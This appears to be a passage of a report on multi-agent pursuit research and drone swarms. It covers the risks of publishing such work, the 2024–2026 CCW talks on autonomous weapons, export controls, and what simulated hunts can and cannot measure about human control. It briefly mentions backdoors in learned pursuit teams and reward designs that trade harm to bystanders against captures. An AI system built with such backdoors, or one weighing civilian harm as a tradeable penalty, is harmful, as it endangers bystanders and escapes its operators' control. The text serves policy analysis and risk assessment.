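The risk of misuse depends more on what researchers release than on whether they publish. A paper on a grid world gives a reader an idea to try. A package with trained weights, flight code and a simulator matched to a drone anyone can buy would save that reader much more work. Without a matching simulator, a user would first have to measure how the drone flies, as Chen and colleagues did.

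MADDPG, PettingZoo and the original Pursuit code are already publicly available, so withholding new papers now could only slow down improvements on them.

### Defence, rescue and early warning

Some of the civilian uses that supporters of open research can cite have little to do with pursuit. Finding a survivor in a collapsed building quickly is a search problem, since the survivor does not flee, and the robots should spread out and avoid covering the same ground twice. Tracking a wildfire is somewhat closer to pursuit, because the fire moves and several drones may have to watch its edges, but the fire does not respond to them. Research on surrounding an agile opponent is of little help in either case.

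In drone defence, a team with nets could catch an intruder over an airport, even one that may dodge, without scattering debris from an explosion. The same team could also stop a drone that carries medicine or films a war crime. Whether the capture counts as defence depends on the user's purpose, which is not part of the reward.

Another argument for publishing methods is that it lets other researchers find faults in them. Some faults in pursuit teams, such as backdoors and reliance on one opponent's habits, are hard to see. An army or other buyer that knows about these faults can test for them before arming the system.

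Publication also helps attackers. A list of faults is useful to someone who wants to repair an attacking team. Sharma and colleagues' method for identifying pursuers from the evader's path might help a defender recognise an attack, and similar methods might help an attacker predict where a target will run.

Whether the harm outweighs these benefits depends on who would use the work and what they could use instead, which capture rates don't measure. The evidence so far supports caution about releasing complete systems for particular drones. It gives little support for keeping the games themselves secret, since they contribute little to a weapon and armies that want them can probably reproduce them.

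### Rules on autonomous weapons

The law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons, although no treaty deals specifically with them. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Governments have discussed more specific rules for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that already covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

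A group of government experts held 30 days of formal meetings on the subject between 2024 and 2026, and adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the report the following week, according to the automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group had agreed on elements for a possible instrument:

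- a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems
- confirmation that the law of armed conflict applies to them
- a requirement for human judgement and control
- measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life, on the principle that people must be able to understand its likely effects in different circumstances
- measures on responsibility and accountability

The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system counts even if a person has set the parameters of its targets. The final wording may differ, since Austria's delegate said that a few delegations brought fundamental changes to the text at the last minute.

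Under the draft, a pursuit policy alone is not a weapon system because it includes no weapon. If someone put it on armed drones, much would depend on who chose the target. An operator who points out one vehicle has selected it, even if the drones then chase it by themselves. In the Pursuit grid world, the pursuers work out for themselves which evaders to surround. An armed team that did this would be selecting its own targets, even if an operator had told it to attack only a certain type of vehicle, because the team would still choose which vehicles of that type to attack.

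The consensus on the report hid a disagreement about what should follow. At the same meeting, four delegations described the next step as follows:

| Country | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Russia | Existing law is enough, and each state should choose its own methods of human control |
| United Kingdom | A new mandate should build on the report and stay within the CCW |
| Austria | Negotiations on a protocol should start, because further deliberation will not settle the open issues |
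| China | The conference should agree by consensus on a mandate acceptable to all |

Pressure for a binding agreement was strong. The UN General Assembly had already asked the parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". The ICRC considered the experts' draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and in the weeks before the conference 163 states backed a new resolution in a General Assembly committee. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other countries formally proposed that the conference start negotiations.

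The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without doing so. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to Khaama Press, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach.

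The choice of verb leaves the legal status of the result open. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) explains that under the new mandate, the experts will draft an instrument and also recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty remained possible. Campaigners called the mandate watered-down. Both descriptions are fair, because the parties have committed for the first time to producing a text, but any one of them can still prevent its adoption.

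Negotiations could start without consensus. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, points to Article 8 of the CCW, under which a negotiating conference can be convened if a majority of the parties, 65 or more, agree. The 100 or so supporters of binding rules could use Article 8 if enough of them are parties to the CCW. Any resulting agreement would not bind states that declined to join, which might include the countries with the most advanced weapons.

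The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target people and autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably. The second category could be important for learned teams because their designers often do not know what strategy a reward will produce. In hide-and-seek, for example, the seekers unexpectedly learned to ride boxes. A success rate of 99.9% against one evader would not satisfy a requirement to understand a weapon's effects in different circumstances. Developers would at least have to test the team against new opponents, in new places and with some of its members missing.

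### Rules on publishing

The elements that In den Bosch listed concern weapons and their use and include no rule about publishing research. Export controls are also unlikely to restrict publication. The US Export Administration Regulations have long exempted most technology and software published without restrictions. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about forty countries coordinate controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses, similarly exempts basic scientific research and technology in the public domain.

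These exemptions would normally cover a paper on a simulated hunt and its openly released code, but they may not cover practical help. An engineer who adapts a public pursuit policy to a foreign army's drones may need a licence, and so may a company that exports the drones. The rules therefore get stricter roughly as the work becomes more useful for a weapon, although a freely published package for a common drone could fall outside them. Decisions about such packages rest mostly with the researchers and their funders.

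### What a simulated hunt can measure

Simulations can help show how much a team's ability depends on its size. When Gupta and colleagues had simulated two-legged robots carry a package, performance fell as the number of walkers grew, partly because the task became harder to learn. They also trained a policy on a range of team sizes, using mostly teams of two at first and moving to larger ones once the reward passed a threshold. This policy did better than policies trained for a single size, though it also received more training. Someone who doubled the size of a drone fleet could not assume that a published policy would work for all the drones.

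A simulation can also measure how well a team survives losses. The table gives the chance that enough drones get through if a defender has an even chance of stopping each one, independently of the others.

| Drones sent | At least four get through | At least one gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6% | 94% |
| 8 | 64% | 99.6% |
| 12 | 93% | 99.98% |

A team needs large reserves to surround a target but very few to touch it, and an explosive drone's task is closer to touching. The surround game is therefore a better model of containing or following a target than of striking one, and relying on a team's record in it could lead to badly underestimating the danger from drones that attack separately. Teamwork would still matter against a target that can outrun or dodge a lone drone.

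These measurements have little bearing on groups of language-model agents, which start with broad knowledge and can plan together in words. Most pursuers in these games learn from scratch and cannot send messages.

The game also leaves out intent and the law on targeting, which both bear on misuse. The same policy with the same reward could chase a hostile drone or a fleeing person. Every evader in Pursuit is a legitimate target, and there are no bystanders. A designer could add bystanders and penalise the team for harming them, but the pursuers would then trade that penalty off against captures, as they do with collisions. With a reward of 10 for a capture and a penalty of 100 for harming a bystander, a certain capture would be worth making whenever the risk of harm was below 10%. Commanders must also weigh expected harm to civilians against military advantage under the law, but the law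 forbids deliberate attacks on civilians outright. A person would have to set the reward and penalty by judging a particular situation, which the game does not contain.

A designer could partly measure human control by adding an operator who can call off the hunt and counting how often the pursuers stop in time. In the net study, hunts against the strongest evader lasted 3.7 seconds on average. An operator who had to approve each capture would have less time than that to see what the drones had found, judge whether it was a lawful target and respond. The simulation cannot show whether a person could make that judgement well. The ICRC is concerned that users of autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, and an operator who approves every request within three seconds may not know either.
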